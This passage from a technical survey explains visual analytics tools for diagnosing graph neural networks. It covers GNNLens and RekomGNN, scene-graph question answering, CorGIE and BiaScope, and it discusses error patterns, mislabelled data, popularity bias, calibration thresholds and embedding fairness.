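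Suppose 100 papers about theory are misclassified. If the GNN matches GNNWUF on 70 of them, a band 70 units wide runs from "theory" to the box for that pattern, and the other 30 papers form narrower bands. The developer can click the wide band and examine those 70 papers in the other views.

The more familiar confusion matrix tabulates true classes against predicted ones, so it has room for only two of these variables. On a graph with eight classes, the true class and three predictions have $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible combinations. Parallel coordinates would draw a line for each node. This works well for continuous measurements, but nodes with identical categories would have identical lines, and 300 nodes could look like one. In *Parallel Sets*, Kosara, Bendix and Hauser (2006) emphasize that the method displays frequencies instead of individual data points.

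A developer who selects only the errors can still misread a wide band, so they also need to check the correct predictions before calling something an error pattern. For example, if the nearest training node has the wrong label for 80% of misclassified papers, that looks like a cause, but it doesn't explain the errors if the same is true of 80% of correctly classified papers.

The Projection View then lays out the selected nodes in four scatter plots. Unlike the usual t-SNE plot of a model's embeddings, these place nodes close together if they have similar predictions or metrics, even if the GNN represents them differently. One plot compares the three models' predictions, and the others cover the neighbours' labels, the nearest training nodes and the training nodes with similar features.

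Each plot needs a definition of distance between nodes. For the comparison of predictions, GNNLens adds 1 for every class label on which two nodes differ, and then adds the square of the difference in the GNN's confidence:

$$d(i,j)^2 = \sum_k \mathbf{1}\big[\ell_k(i) \neq \ell_k(j)\big] + (p_i - p_j)^2$$

Here $\ell_k(i)$ is one of the class labels that the plot compares for node $i$, such as the MLP's prediction, and $p_i$ is the GNN's confidence. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Take two nodes that differ only in the GNN's prediction and its confidence, which is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other:

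$$d^2 = 1 + (0.9 - 0.6)^2 = 1 + 0.09 = 1.09$$

The distance is about 1.04, but it would be only 0.3 if the GNN had predicted the same class for both nodes. Labels therefore affect the distance much more than confidence does, and nodes in the plot tend to group by their pattern of agreement. The formula also gives all mistakes the same weight, so confusing two closely related product categories counts as much as confusing two unrelated ones.

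GNNLens draws each node as a glyph, a small symbol whose parts show the values used in that plot, because a plain dot would show only that a node is similar to the nodes plotted near it, not in what respect. With glyphs, the developer can see that a cluster consists of, say, nodes on which the GNN and GNNWUF agree, without opening them one at a time. But a glyph needs much more space than a dot because its parts have to be large enough to tell apart.

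After selecting a group of errors, the developer uses two views to form hypotheses about individual nodes. The Graph View shows the nodes with their neighbours, and might show that a misclassified paper is surrounded by papers on another topic. The Feature Matrix View shows the nodes' features, and might show that the paper shares few words with any training paper of its own class. GNNLens can also load subgraphs produced by GNNExplainer.

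### Badly placed training nodes on Amazon Photo

In one of their two case studies, Jin and colleagues examined a GNN trained on Amazon Photo. The graph's 7,650 nodes are products in eight categories, and its links join products that customers often buy together. The model classified 91.15% of them correctly and got 677 wrong. (Those errors are 8.85% of all 7,650 products, so the accuracy figure must include the products used for training.)

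The team found that for 264 of the 331 products in class 7 (80%), most of the nearest training nodes had a different label from the product. In class 0, most of the nearest training nodes had the same label as the product for 355 of the 369 products (96%). This suggests that a developer could try labeling more products from class 7, especially in the parts of the graph where other classes surround them.

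The comparison with class 0 makes the finding more convincing. The two classes are about the same size, so the rarity of class 7 can't be the whole explanation. The count also covers every product in each class, not just the errors, which avoids the problem with wide bands described above.

This doesn't establish the cause, though. Customers may buy class 7 products mainly alongside products from other categories, so most of the class 7 products' neighbours and nearest training nodes would belong to other classes. The wrong labels nearby would then result from low homophily, and adding training nodes might help less than expected, because message passing would still mix in the features of the other products. The neighbour consistency metric can help a developer distinguish these explanations. A better test would be to label more class 7 products, retrain the model, and compare it with a model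 trained with the same number of extra labels on randomly chosen products.

### When the label is wrong

The other case study used Cora-ML, another version of the Cora citation graph. In some of the apparent errors, the GNN's prediction was reasonable and the paper's recorded topic was wrong.

A developer might notice such a paper because all three models predict the same class, and the paper's neighbours and vocabulary also match that class. This doesn't prove that the label is wrong. A correctly labelled paper can have both unusual vocabulary and unusual citations for its class, so someone still has to read it to check the label.

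Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023) automated the search for mislabelled nodes with *GraphCleaner* and found that such nodes are fairly common. Their method compares a node's label with a trained GNN's prediction for it, the predictions for its neighbours, and the neighbours' labels. To create training examples, it estimates which classes people are likely to confuse and changes the labels of half the nodes in a validation set accordingly. It then trains a small network to recognize the altered nodes.

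The researchers ran the method on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and read the 30 most suspicious papers from each. On average, 39% were likely or clear mislabels. One PubMed paper about severe hypoglycemia in children with insulin-dependent diabetes was labelled "Type 2 Diabetes", although insulin-dependent diabetes is another name for Type 1. Li and colleagues estimate that at least 6.91% of PubMed is mislabelled or ambiguous. Removing those papers raised a model's measured accuracy from 86.71% to 89.11%.

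An automatic search can give developers a short list to read, but most of the papers on that list were not clear mistakes. 6.91% is large compared with many improvements that researchers report on such benchmarks. A developer who changes the model to fix these "errors" could make it worse.

Starting from wrong predictions also produces a biased sample of mislabelled nodes. If the GNN has learned a labelling mistake in the data, its wrong prediction matches the recorded label and counts as correct, so the node never appears among the errors. Correcting only the labels that disagree with the model's predictions will therefore inflate its accuracy. A fair check would also sample nodes where the prediction and the recorded label agree.

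### What a separately trained model can't prove

When the GNN and GNNWUF predict the same wrong topic, the developer can see that they agree but not whether the GNN relied on the links. They are separate networks with separate weights, so they can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, the GNN might have relied on a few misleading words in the paper, while the citations misled GNNWUF, which never received the words.

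Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because training involves chance. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained 50 copies of the same model on each of seven datasets, changing only the random starting weights. The copies had almost the same accuracy but made different mistakes. For a GCN, another copy gave a different prediction for about a quarter of the nodes that one copy got wrong on Amazon Photo, and for a third on Amazon Computers. At the Amazon Photo rate, about 170 of the 677 wrong predictions in the case study would change if the team trained the same GNN again.

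If two copies of one model differ this much, some of the disagreement between a GNN and an MLP must also be due to chance. As a precaution, developers can train several copies of all three models and trust only the patterns that persist across them. Klabunde and Lemmerich found that predictions for central nodes were usually more stable, so developers should be especially careful when interpreting errors on less central nodes.

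*Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) shows that GNNs tend to use links even when ignoring them would give a better solution. It also proves that if the correct answer doesn't depend on the links, a GNN is not guaranteed to learn to ignore them, even with infinite data. Agreement between the GNN and GNNWUF therefore doesn't show that the links were informative. A group of nodes that the MLP gets right and the GNN gets wrong could be a sign of this kind of overfitting, so it is one of the more useful patterns to look for in GNNLens.

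More direct evidence has to come from the trained GNN itself. *Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs* (2026) freezes the model, including the messages that each node receives. For each wrong prediction, it searches for a different weighting of those messages that would make the frozen classifier choose the true class. Across eight datasets and eight GNN architectures, such a weighting existed for 59.2% of the errors, ranging from 29.5% on CiteSeer to 73.1% on Chameleon. For those nodes, the model had received evidence for the true class but weighted it wrongly.

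Finding a suitable weighting rules out the possibility that the messages contained nothing usable, which the comparison models leave open. But the search is given the true class in advance, so its success doesn't show that any training procedure would find that weighting. If the search fails, there may still be useful information elsewhere in the graph.

A developer can also change the input and run the same model again. If deleting three citations corrects the prediction, the original prediction depended on those citations, whatever GNNWUF predicted. GNNLens doesn't allow this, and its designers left it to future work. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* lets users edit the graph and see the predictions change immediately.

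### Labels, tasks and crowding

Without true labels, developers have no set of errors to start from and can't calculate neighbour label consistency, but a few parts of GNNLens would still be useful. A developer could compare the three models' predictions, measure the distance to the nearest training node, and check whether nearby training nodes have the class that the GNN predicts. These checks could help identify doubtful predictions, but couldn't confirm that any of them is wrong.

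The tool also handles only node classification. In link prediction, an error belongs to a pair of nodes, and a metric such as neighbour label consistency has no obvious equivalent. In graph classification, the error belongs to a whole graph. Developers could probably adapt the comparison models to both tasks, since features or links can be withheld from almost any GNN, but they would need to redesign most of the metrics and glyphs.

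A more immediate problem is that the projections become cluttered at about 300 glyphs, fewer than half of the 677 errors on Amazon Photo, a small graph. On a graph the size of ogbn-arxiv, a model with 90% accuracy would make about 17,000 errors. Developers have to narrow the selection with Parallel Sets first, which may hide patterns that cross the chosen categories.

Alternatively, users can describe a suspicious pattern and have a program search for it. *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates SliceGXQ, a system that answers queries about the structures behind a prediction at each layer of a GNN. In one scenario, a user investigates errors in a model that detects fraud on the YelpChi graph. Changes in the explanation point to the third layer, so the user retrains that layer and reruns the query to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. The demonstration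 also includes a product graph with 1.57 million nodes and 264 million links, far more than GNNLens could draw. However, users have to know roughly what to query, whereas Parallel Sets can reveal a wide band that nobody expected.

### Errors in questions about pictures

In *Visual explainable artificial intelligence for graph-based visual question answering*, Künzel, Munz-Körner and colleagues (2025) at the University of Stuttgart present a tool for diagnosing models that answer questions about a photograph, such as "What is under the desk?" The model receives the question and a scene graph, but not the photograph itself. In the scene graph, the nodes are objects with attributes such as colour, and the links are relations such as "on" or "holding". The tool draws the graph over the photograph, so users can see at once if the graph is missing something.

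Two browsers help users find suspicious cases among about 86,000 images and more than a million questions. The scene browser filters images by the contents of their graphs and sorts them by the number of objects or relations. The researchers used it to find 781 scenes with neither objects nor relations. The evaluation browser lists questions with the model's five highest-scoring answers and can group the results by the objects that received the most weight. Of the two, it is closer in purpose to GNNLens because it helps users find the kinds of question the model gets wrong.

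For a single question, the tool displays two sets of numbers from inside the model. The size of a node shows its weight $\alpha_i$ in the readout, which is a weighted sum of the node embeddings $x_i$:

$$x_{\text{scene}} = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The opacity of a link shows how much attention the model gave it in a chosen layer. These attention values come from the model under examination, unlike the predictions of GNNLens's comparison models. Their meaning is still not obvious, because five rounds of message passing mix information from other objects into each node before the model calculates $\alpha_i$. A large "desk" node may therefore carry information about the computer beneath it.

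The node weights were a reasonable guide to where to look first. Künzel and colleagues checked how often the names and attributes of nodes shared words with the model's answer. When at least one node shared words with the answer, the node with the largest weight shared the most, or tied for the most, in 82% of cases. The link weights were much less helpful, and one expert who tried the tool called them useless. They only sometimes highlighted a relevant relation, and the layer that did so varied from question to question.

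Künzel and colleagues list seven sources of error: a missing scene graph, a missing object, a missing attribute, a missing relation, an incorrect label, a "ghost" object that isn't in the picture, and a question with several correct answers. In one scene, the graph labelled a man's beard as a "bear". In another, the model was asked what was under the desk and answered "desk", because the graph had no link between the desk and the computer below it. After a user added the relation "under", the model answered "computer".

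The tool can therefore test a suspected cause, which GNNLens can't. But a corrected answer doesn't always mean the user has corrected the data. For a picture of zebras, the model answered "Where are the zebras?" with "sky", and gave the largest weight to a cloud. The researchers added the attribute "sand" to the cloud, and the model answered "sand". They count this as a correct prediction, but the attribute is false and could cause a wrong answer to the next question. Adding the relation "on" between a zebra and the ground also produced an acceptable answer, and that edit described the picture accurately.

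The model could be confident in a wrong prediction when data was missing. One picture of an elephant had no scene graph, and when the researchers asked what was in it, the model predicted "chair" with 100% confidence. Chairs are common in the dataset, so the model was apparently relying on what it had learned in training.

In a study, ten experts from the researchers' own institution took an average of 7.5 minutes to find two faulty scenes with the evaluation browser and 9.5 minutes with the scene browser. They then took about six minutes to repair three scenes well enough for the model to answer one question about each. They criticized the tool because manual correction doesn't scale. At two minutes per scene, fixing just the 781 empty scenes would take 26 hours, and each would still need a full description before the model could answer other questions about it.

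## Judging recommendations without correct answers

Unlike GNNLens users, RekomGNN users have no list of errors to start from. Their graph comes from a data catalogue, which records an organization's databases, datasets and analysis workbooks, how each was made from the others, and which analysts own or have viewed them. The graph has 211,515 nodes and 459,150 links, so only about one in 49,000 possible pairs is linked. The GNN can give any unlinked pair a probability, and the pairs with high probabilities become recommendations.

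A missing link between an analyst and a workbook may mean that the workbook is irrelevant or that the analyst never came across it. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) warns that treating every missing interaction as a dislike therefore gives biased probabilities. Brumar and colleagues expect a good model to give high probabilities to pairs that are already linked, but they know of no such rule for unlinked pairs. Even distant nodes may belong to the same community (a group of nodes with many links among themselves), and nodes with no path between them may have similar features.

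### From a source node to a star rating

The engineer chooses a source node, which is usually an analyst but can also be a workbook or dataset that the analyst is using. Every other node is then a possible recommendation. RekomGNN can't usefully display more than 200,000 of them, so it takes a stratified sample, drawing some nodes from each part of the probability range. The engineer can repeat the draw to see others.

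A table lists each recommended node with its type, its probability and several values calculated from the graph, including the length of the shortest path to the source node, the community, and the centrality, which measures how prominent a node is in the network. The engineer can sort or filter the table to find an item they think the model should recommend. The calculated values can be misleading. One workbook in the published example has a path length of 0, which would normally mean that it is the source node. Its centrality is also 0, so the path length probably means that no path exists. If so, sorting by path length would list an unconnected item as the closest.

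Next to the table, a histogram for each of the six node types shows how the probabilities are distributed. If all databases have the same probability, their features may give the model very little information. A scatter plot below the histograms always has probability on the vertical axis. The engineer drags attributes onto the horizontal axis to see which vary with probability. In one example, user nodes had lower probabilities than other types in every community.

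Two further views show selected recommendations in more detail. The probability-attribute rank view takes the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring items of each type and draws each item as a pair of rectangles. The left rectangle's colour shows probability and the right one's shows a chosen attribute, such as centrality, with darker colours for higher values. If two items have similar centrality but very different probabilities, something other than centrality must explain the difference. The other view is a UMAP projection of the embeddings. If a database is surrounded only by other databases in this projection, the model may have learned little about it beyond its type.

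Hovering over a table row enlarges the matching points in the plots, and brushing a histogram or the scatter plot filters the other plots. Brushing doesn't filter the table, because the designers found filtering it disorienting. The engineer gives recommendations star ratings in the table and exports them as a file. After changing the model, they can import the new results and check the items they flagged.

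### What the sample leaves out

Brumar and colleagues chose sampling because grouping nodes together would have hidden trends and outliers. Sampling can also hide rare failures. The paper doesn't give a sample size, but as a hypothetical example, RekomGNN might draw 500 nodes, 50 from each of ten probability bands. If the top band contained 2,000 nodes, 20 of which were obsolete datasets that nobody should use, a simple random sample of 500 from the whole graph would miss all 20 about 95% of the time. Sampling by band would miss them all about 60% of the time, and five separate draws by band would all miss them about 8% of the time.

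Stratification helps, but an engineer who already suspects obsolete datasets would do better to search the full list. If the sample takes equal numbers from every band, a histogram of the sampled nodes will make rare scores look more common than they are in the full graph, unless the tool corrects for this. The top five items in a sample may also differ from the five that the analyst would receive, so the engineer should inspect the top of the full ranking as well.

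### Whether to draw the input graph

RekomGNN's designers show calculated values such as path length and community instead of a drawing, which their collaborators didn't seem to need. Research on reading graphs supports this choice for path length. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 22 people with computing backgrounds looked for the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in drawings of 25 to 175 nodes. Participants failed more than half the time on graphs of more than 100 nodes when there were two links per node, and on graphs of 50 nodes or more when there were six. Measurements of brain activity suggested that people gave up on the hardest drawings. The catalogue has about 2.2 links per node, close to the sparser graphs in the study, but two thousand times as many nodes as the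 sparse graphs on which participants usually failed.

However, path length also discards information. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a shopper who bought a vanilla cookie and is recommended vanilla ice cream. One path joins the two products through the attribute "vanilla" and another through "grocery". Both paths have the same length, so a table like RekomGNN's would show the same number for each. But "grocery" connects to so many products that it is almost no evidence of the shopper's taste. To tell the paths apart, the engineer needs the names of the nodes along them and a rough idea of how many links each node has.

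The size of the catalogue is a weaker argument against drawing, because nobody has to draw all of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the score a GNN with $L$ layers gives a pair of nodes depends only on nodes within $L$ links of either one. An average catalogue node has just over four links, so the relevant part will often be small enough to draw, though not around the most popular items. *The State of the Art in Visualizing Multivariate Networks* (Nobre, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) classifies techniques by how many nodes they display at once, regardless of the full graph's size. It describes tools that let an analyst query for something suspicious, such as a bank account with a fraudulent pattern of transactions, and then expand the network around it. RekomGNN already supports the search step. Its engineers could find a surprising recommendation in the scatter plot and then open a small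 drawing of the paths behind it.

Calculated values can also be hard to explain to others, such as a manager who asks why a centrality of 3 makes a dataset useful. Two of the three experts who tried *ZipLine* (2026), a tool for querying graphs with logical rules, worried that such metrics "may live in the graph space" and have no clear meaning in the field the data comes from.

The best display depends on the question:

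| Question | Suitable display | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do scores fall as items get further from the analyst? | Path length in a scatter plot | It compares hundreds of items at once, and nobody has to count links |
| Does the model favour one node type, one community or popular items? | Histograms and scatter plots | The pattern concerns many recommendations, and a local drawing shows only a few |
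| Is the connection behind a recommendation specific or generic? | Named paths or a small drawing | Paths of equal length can be very different evidence |
| Did a wrong or missing link affect this score? | A drawing of the nodes around the pair | The engineer has to see individual links to recognize the fault |

RekomGNN's collaborators mostly asked questions like the first two, which can be answered without drawing the graph. Developers need a drawing when they use *GNN-VIEW* to look for misplaced links in an ocean model's graph. Testing a suspected link also requires selecting it, which is one reason to keep the graph in the main view, as *InteractiveGNNExplainer* does.

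### Popular items get higher scores

Brumar and colleagues demonstrate RekomGNN with two usage scenarios about Maya, a fictional engineer. The scenarios illustrate what an engineer could notice, but they don't record real engineers at work. The tool has no explanation method, so, as *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* observes, it shows the properties of recommended items but not what caused the model to recommend them. Each pattern Maya finds could have several causes.

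In the second scenario, Maya drags centrality onto the scatter plot's horizontal axis and sees that more central nodes have higher probabilities. The pattern recurs for other analysts. She takes this as validation because the GNN's recommendations agree with a simple baseline that recommends the most popular items to everyone.

Popularity is a respectable baseline. But a GNN that agrees with it has only shown that it can do about as well as a count of links, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal whether it has learned anything more. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, compared 26 link prediction methods on 90 graphs. One of them ignored everything except the number of links $k$ that each node has (its degree):

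$$s_{ij} = k_i k_j$$

The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a method scores a real link above an unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The degree-only method averaged 0.83 and beat more than half of the other methods.

A method that uses only degree, the number of links a node has, can score well because of how the test is usually built. The test draws real links at random, so a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to appear among them as a node with one. It draws the unlinked pairs from all nodes equally, so popular nodes are much rarer there. If degrees follow a log-normal distribution, the formula that Aiyappa and colleagues derive for the degree-only method's AUC simplifies to $\Phi(\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of the logarithm of degree. A spread of 1 gives an AUC of 0.84 without any knowledge of what the nodes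 are. When they drew unlinked pairs with the same preference for popular nodes, the degree-only method fell to 0.54 and last place, while the GCN rose from 14th to 2nd. So a GNN can learn much more than popularity, but the usual test can fail to show it.

The model's design can also produce Maya's correlation. *Networked Inequality* (Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, 2023) shows that for two nodes in the same group, a GCN's link score is often roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their numbers of links within the group. For the same source node, an item with 100 such links will score about twice as high as one with 25, regardless of their content. This result assumes that groups are well separated and well connected inside. RekomGNN's model may not meet those conditions, but its input features include centrality and degree, so popularity can still affect its scores.

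Favouring popular items does harm when it displaces relevant ones. People click on what a system shows them, and those clicks become training data that makes the same items look even more popular. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Faruk and colleagues, 2026) reduced the weight of interactions that popularity had probably driven. Recommendations improved for both popular and niche items, which suggests that at least some of the original preference for popular items was a mistake.

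Maya could test her reading by comparing items with about the same centrality. If the relevant ones still have higher probabilities, the model has learned something besides popularity. She could also compare the top recommendations for analysts who do very different work. If the lists are nearly identical, the GNN adds little beyond a popularity ranking.

### Databases with no path to the analyst

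In the rank view, Maya finds that the top five databases are typically close to the analyst in the graph, while the bottom five have no path to the analyst. She thinks the recommendations lack diversity, since analysts should also discover databases that aren't near them, and gives the bottom five one star each.

The lack of a path may not be the direct cause, because in a two-layer GNN a database six links away also has no input in common with the analyst. The model may instead be using the community feature, or the low centrality of nodes in small, isolated parts of the graph. Training could also contribute, since every recorded link the model learns from joins two nodes in the same connected part of the graph. Comparing the isolated databases with connected ones of similar centrality would help separate these explanations.

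The low scores may also be correct. A database that no one in the analyst's department has used could be a valuable discovery or irrelevant, and Maya can't tell which from the graph. She considers adding synthetic data to connect the separate parts of the graph. This would probably raise the scores of whatever it connected, useful or not, so she should first ask a few analysts whether they would want any of these databases.

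Her ratings are also ambiguous. In the first scenario, she gives one star to a workbook that should have had a higher probability. If another engineer gives one star to an irrelevant item that the model correctly scored low, the two ratings will look the same in the exported file. A developer who trained a model on the file could then push scores in the wrong direction. Separate ratings for the item's usefulness and the score's accuracy would avoid this.

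### Workbooks that never reach 0.5

In the first scenario, the workbooks scored for an analyst all have probabilities between 0 and 0.4. Maya counts an item as recommended only above 0.5, so she concludes that the GNN has too little information about this analyst. She looks up a workbook that the analyst created, and it also scores low. This is good evidence of a problem, because the catalogue records ownership and the model should give such a link a high probability. Maya then brushes the workbooks in the histogram, sees in the scatter plot that their features barely differ, and makes a note to improve the features.

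Weak features are a plausible cause, but the scatter plot shows only one attribute at a time, and attributes that look uninformative separately can be informative together. She could shuffle one feature's values among the workbooks and see whether the scores change. If they don't, the model isn't using that feature much.

The cut-off is more doubtful. If the analyst's own workbook scores 0.35 and the unrelated ones score 0.05, the ranking is right and only the threshold is wrong. A threshold of 0.5 seems natural for a probability, but what a score of 0.5 means depends on how developers trained the model. They usually show it real links together with a few random unlinked pairs, called negatives, since using all the unlinked pairs would take too long. Petrov and Macdonald (2023), in *gSASRec*, study the effect of this on recommenders that predict a user's next item. With $N$ items and $k$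 random negatives for every real choice, an item whose true probability is $P$ ends up with the score

$$\hat{p} = \frac{P}{P + \frac{k}{N-1}(1-P)}$$

With 1,000 items and one negative per real choice, an average item has a true probability of 0.001 and a score of 0.5, while an item with a 1% chance scores 0.91. With nine negatives, the average item's score falls to 0.1 and the 1% item's to 0.53, although the user's preferences are the same. Petrov and Macdonald did not study GNNs, but developers usually train GNN link predictors with random negatives too. Brumar and colleagues don't report how they chose their negatives, but they do report that scores for curated data sources had a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.5 for most users. If they used one negative per link, 0.5 could be the score of an average item, and Maya's cut-off would divide the sources roughly in half.

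Measurements on GNNs confirm that link scores can be far from real frequencies. *In-n-Out* (Nascimento, Mesquita and colleagues, 2024) used reliability diagrams, which plot the average score in each bin against the share of pairs that are really linked. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. On the PubMed citation graph, fewer than 5% of the pairs that one model scored at about 0.6 were real links. The paper's correction divides each raw score by a positive number before converting it to a probability, and it had lower calibration error than existing methods in 29 of 35 experiments. But this division can't move the probability across 0.5, so a pair with a score of 0.6 and a real chance of 5% would stay above Maya's threshold.

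A GNN's scores can also be too low. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), a GNN scores links between detector signals to reconstruct particle tracks. It gave many real links such low scores that the best cut-off was 0.01. Calibrating the scores then raised tracking efficiency only from 94.4% to 94.5%, so the well-chosen cut-off had already compensated for most of the effect of the low scores. Finding that cut-off required knowing which links were real.

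Reusing a calibration correction from another graph is risky. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested this on non-GNN scores for regulatory links between genes. Corrections fitted to one dataset left calibration errors of 0.32 to 0.42 on another, compared with at most 0.031 for corrections fitted and applied within the same dataset.

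Conformal prediction replaces the fixed threshold with a target error rate. For each pair it returns "link", "no link" or both, and the true answer should be missing no more often than the target allows. *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (2026) adapts this to GNNs by giving more weight to feedback from similar earlier cases. The method still needs the correct answers to those cases, and meeting the target can leave many pairs undecided. In the gene study, with a 5% error target, one method narrowed only 13.4% of its answers to a single option.

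A recommender can avoid the threshold by showing each analyst the ten highest-ranked items, which only requires ranking the items well. To check the ranking, RekomGNN's users could build a small test set from their star ratings. They would mix top-ranked items with popular items that the model ranked low, and rate them all without seeing the probabilities, which the table currently shows in the same row as the stars. Analysts would be better raters than engineers because they know which datasets they would open.

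## Comparing learned embeddings with the input graph

Because a GNN makes its predictions from embeddings, the cause of a strange recommendation or a group of errors may be visible in them. Developers can check whether nodes with similar embeddings are also close together in the input graph and, if not, what else they have in common.

### When a mismatch is a mistake

Suppose two papers on the same topic are eight citations apart. In a two-layer GNN they have no input in common, but the model applies the same learned functions to both. If the papers and their neighbours use similar words, their embeddings will be similar, as they should be if the goal is to predict topics. Linked nodes can also rightly have very different embeddings. A fraudulent account may have links only to honest customers, and a model that detects fraud has to separate the account from those customers.

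A perfect match between the embedding and the graph can even be a bad sign. If two papers cite each other and share all their other neighbours, the sum in the GCN formula from the first section is the same for both. The GCN then gives them the same embedding, which agrees with the graph but leaves the model unable to distinguish the papers, however different their words are.

### Counting shared neighbours

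A simple way to measure agreement is to list a node's neighbours in the graph, list the nodes with the most similar embeddings, and see how many appear on both lists. With $N$ for the graph neighbours and $M$ for the nearest nodes in the embedding,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N \cap M|}{|N \cup M|}$$

For example, node A might have graph neighbours B, C, D and E, while its four nearest nodes in the embedding are B, C, F and G. The lists share two of their six distinct nodes, so the overlap is one third.

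That overlap is far more than chance would produce. In a graph the size of Cora, four randomly chosen nodes would include an average of 0.006 of A's four neighbours. It is more useful to ask how F and G differ from D and E. If F and G share A's features and D and E don't, the model has probably given features more weight than links at this node.

The measure can be misleadingly low for nodes with many links. If a node has 100 neighbours and the developer lists only its four nearest nodes in the embedding, the overlap can't exceed 4%. Making the two lists equally long avoids this.

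Developers can also compare two embeddings of the same objects, such as those from before and after retraining. *Embedding Comparator* calculates how similar each object's nearest neighbours are in the two embeddings. It highlights the objects that changed most and least, because users worried that they were choosing objects to inspect unsystematically.

### From a group in the embedding to its neighbourhood

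CorGIE, the tool presented in *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), is designed to show which features or links a group of nodes has in common, which an overlap score can't do. It treats the data as three spaces: the topology (which nodes link to which), the node features and the embedding. Two nodes can be close in one space and far apart in another.

The task abstraction has two parts. The user *specifies* some nodes in one space, for example by drawing a rectangle around a cluster in a UMAP plot of the embedding. The user then looks for what *corresponds* to them in the other spaces. Linked views show where the same nodes are in the graph and how their feature values are distributed. A developer could interpret the possible combinations roughly as follows:

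| In the embedding | In the graph | Features | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Far apart | Similar | The model groups these nodes by their features |
| Close | Close | Different | Message passing has blended the nodes, which helps if linked nodes tend to have the same label |
| Close | Far apart | Different | Their neighbours may be alike, or the model may give most nodes nearly the same embedding |
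| Far apart | Close | Similar | Something else separates them, such as neighbours that only one of them has |

An ordinary drawing of the whole graph doesn't help much with this, because the selected nodes may be scattered across it. CorGIE's main contribution is the K-hop layout, which rearranges the graph around one or more groups of nodes the user selects, called focal groups. The layout places the nodes one link away from the focal groups together, then the nodes two links away, and so on up to K links. Within these sets, it uses UMAP to position the nodes so that clusters are visible.

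Arranging the graph by hops suits GNNs because, if K equals the number of layers, the layout separates the nodes that could have affected the focal groups' embeddings from those that couldn't. With two focal groups, the user can also see whether they link to the same neighbours or different ones.

In one of the two usage scenarios, the focal groups are two groups of users in a graph of users and movies. If users are linked only to movies, the first hop contains the movies and the second contains other users who share movies with the focal groups. If the two groups were far apart in the embedding but linked to mostly the same movies, the developer would next check the users' features for an explanation. The other scenario uses Cora, whose papers have known topics, so a developer can check whether clusters in the embedding follow topics, citations or both.

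The designers also ran a case study with five GNN experts, one of whom explored Cora in some detail. An earlier version of *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* reports two experts. The scenarios and the study were meant to evaluate the tool's functionality and usability. They show how a developer can trace a group of nodes from the embedding back to its neighbourhood, but a correspondence found this way is only a correlation. If a cluster of users has both similar features and similar movies, a developer can't tell from the display how much each contributed to the cluster.

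Using UMAP in the K-hop layout also creates a risk. A user who sees clusters in both the embedding plot and the layout of neighbours may think the second confirms the first, but UMAP produced both and could have exaggerated the clusters in each. The links are safer evidence because the user can count them.

### Choosing between embedding models

Developers choosing between embedding models may want to know which properties of the graph each one preserves. *EmbeddingVis* (2018) was an early tool for this, and GEMvis is a later one. According to Pichler's *Visual Analytics for Graph Deep Learning* (2024), GEMvis links a drawing of the graph to a plot of the embedding and calculates nine metrics for each node, including its degree, its closeness (how near it is to all the other nodes) and its eccentricity (its distance from the farthest one). Each metric has an axis in a parallel coordinates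 plot, where a user can select the nodes with the highest degree and see whether a model has kept them together or scattered them.

GEMvis also scores how well each model preserves a particular metric, and users can adjust the model's settings and compare again. A high score isn't always desirable, though. An embedding that preserves degree very well would help a recommender keep favouring popular items. The developer has to decide which properties matter for the task before using the scores to judge which model is better.

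### Nodes that an embedding treats badly

BiaScope, by Rissaki, Scarone and colleagues (2022), in *BiaScope*, looks for unfairness in embeddings before anyone uses them for a particular task. It applies two definitions. The individual one starts from the idea that similar nodes should be treated similarly, and takes nodes that are close in the graph as similar. A node's unfairness is the sum of its squared distances in the embedding to all nodes within $k$ links:

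$$\text{score}(u,k) = \sum_{v \in N(u,k)} \lVert Y_u - Y_v \rVert^2$$

Here $Y_u$ is the embedding of node $u$, and $N(u,k)$ is the set of nodes within $k$ links of it. In the researchers' small example, node A scores 17 when $k = 1$ and 81 when $k = 2$, because the second hop adds a node at a distance of 8. The tool then divides each score by the node's degree and by the highest result in that embedding, so all scores lie between 0 and 1.

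Under the group definition, BiaScope treats the $k$ unlinked nodes with the most similar embeddings as a node's recommendations and calculates what share of them belong to a given group, such as one gender. It subtracts this share from an equal share. If eight of ten recommended friends belong to one of two genders, the score for that gender is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. The target is equal representation regardless of the population's makeup, so if 60% of the people in a network are of one gender, recommendations in proportion to the population would score $-0.1$ for that gender.

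BiaScope draws the same graph twice, side by side, with darker nodes where an embedding is more unfair. Selecting a node opens a closer view that shows its part of the graph beside a PCA plot of the relevant embeddings. The researchers use a Facebook network of 4,039 people and about 88,000 friendships to compare Node2Vec, which learns embeddings from random walks through the graph, with HGCN, a graph convolutional network that uses curved space. Node2Vec's nodes were lighter overall. HGCN's unfairness was concentrated in a few communities, which an average score would not have shown.

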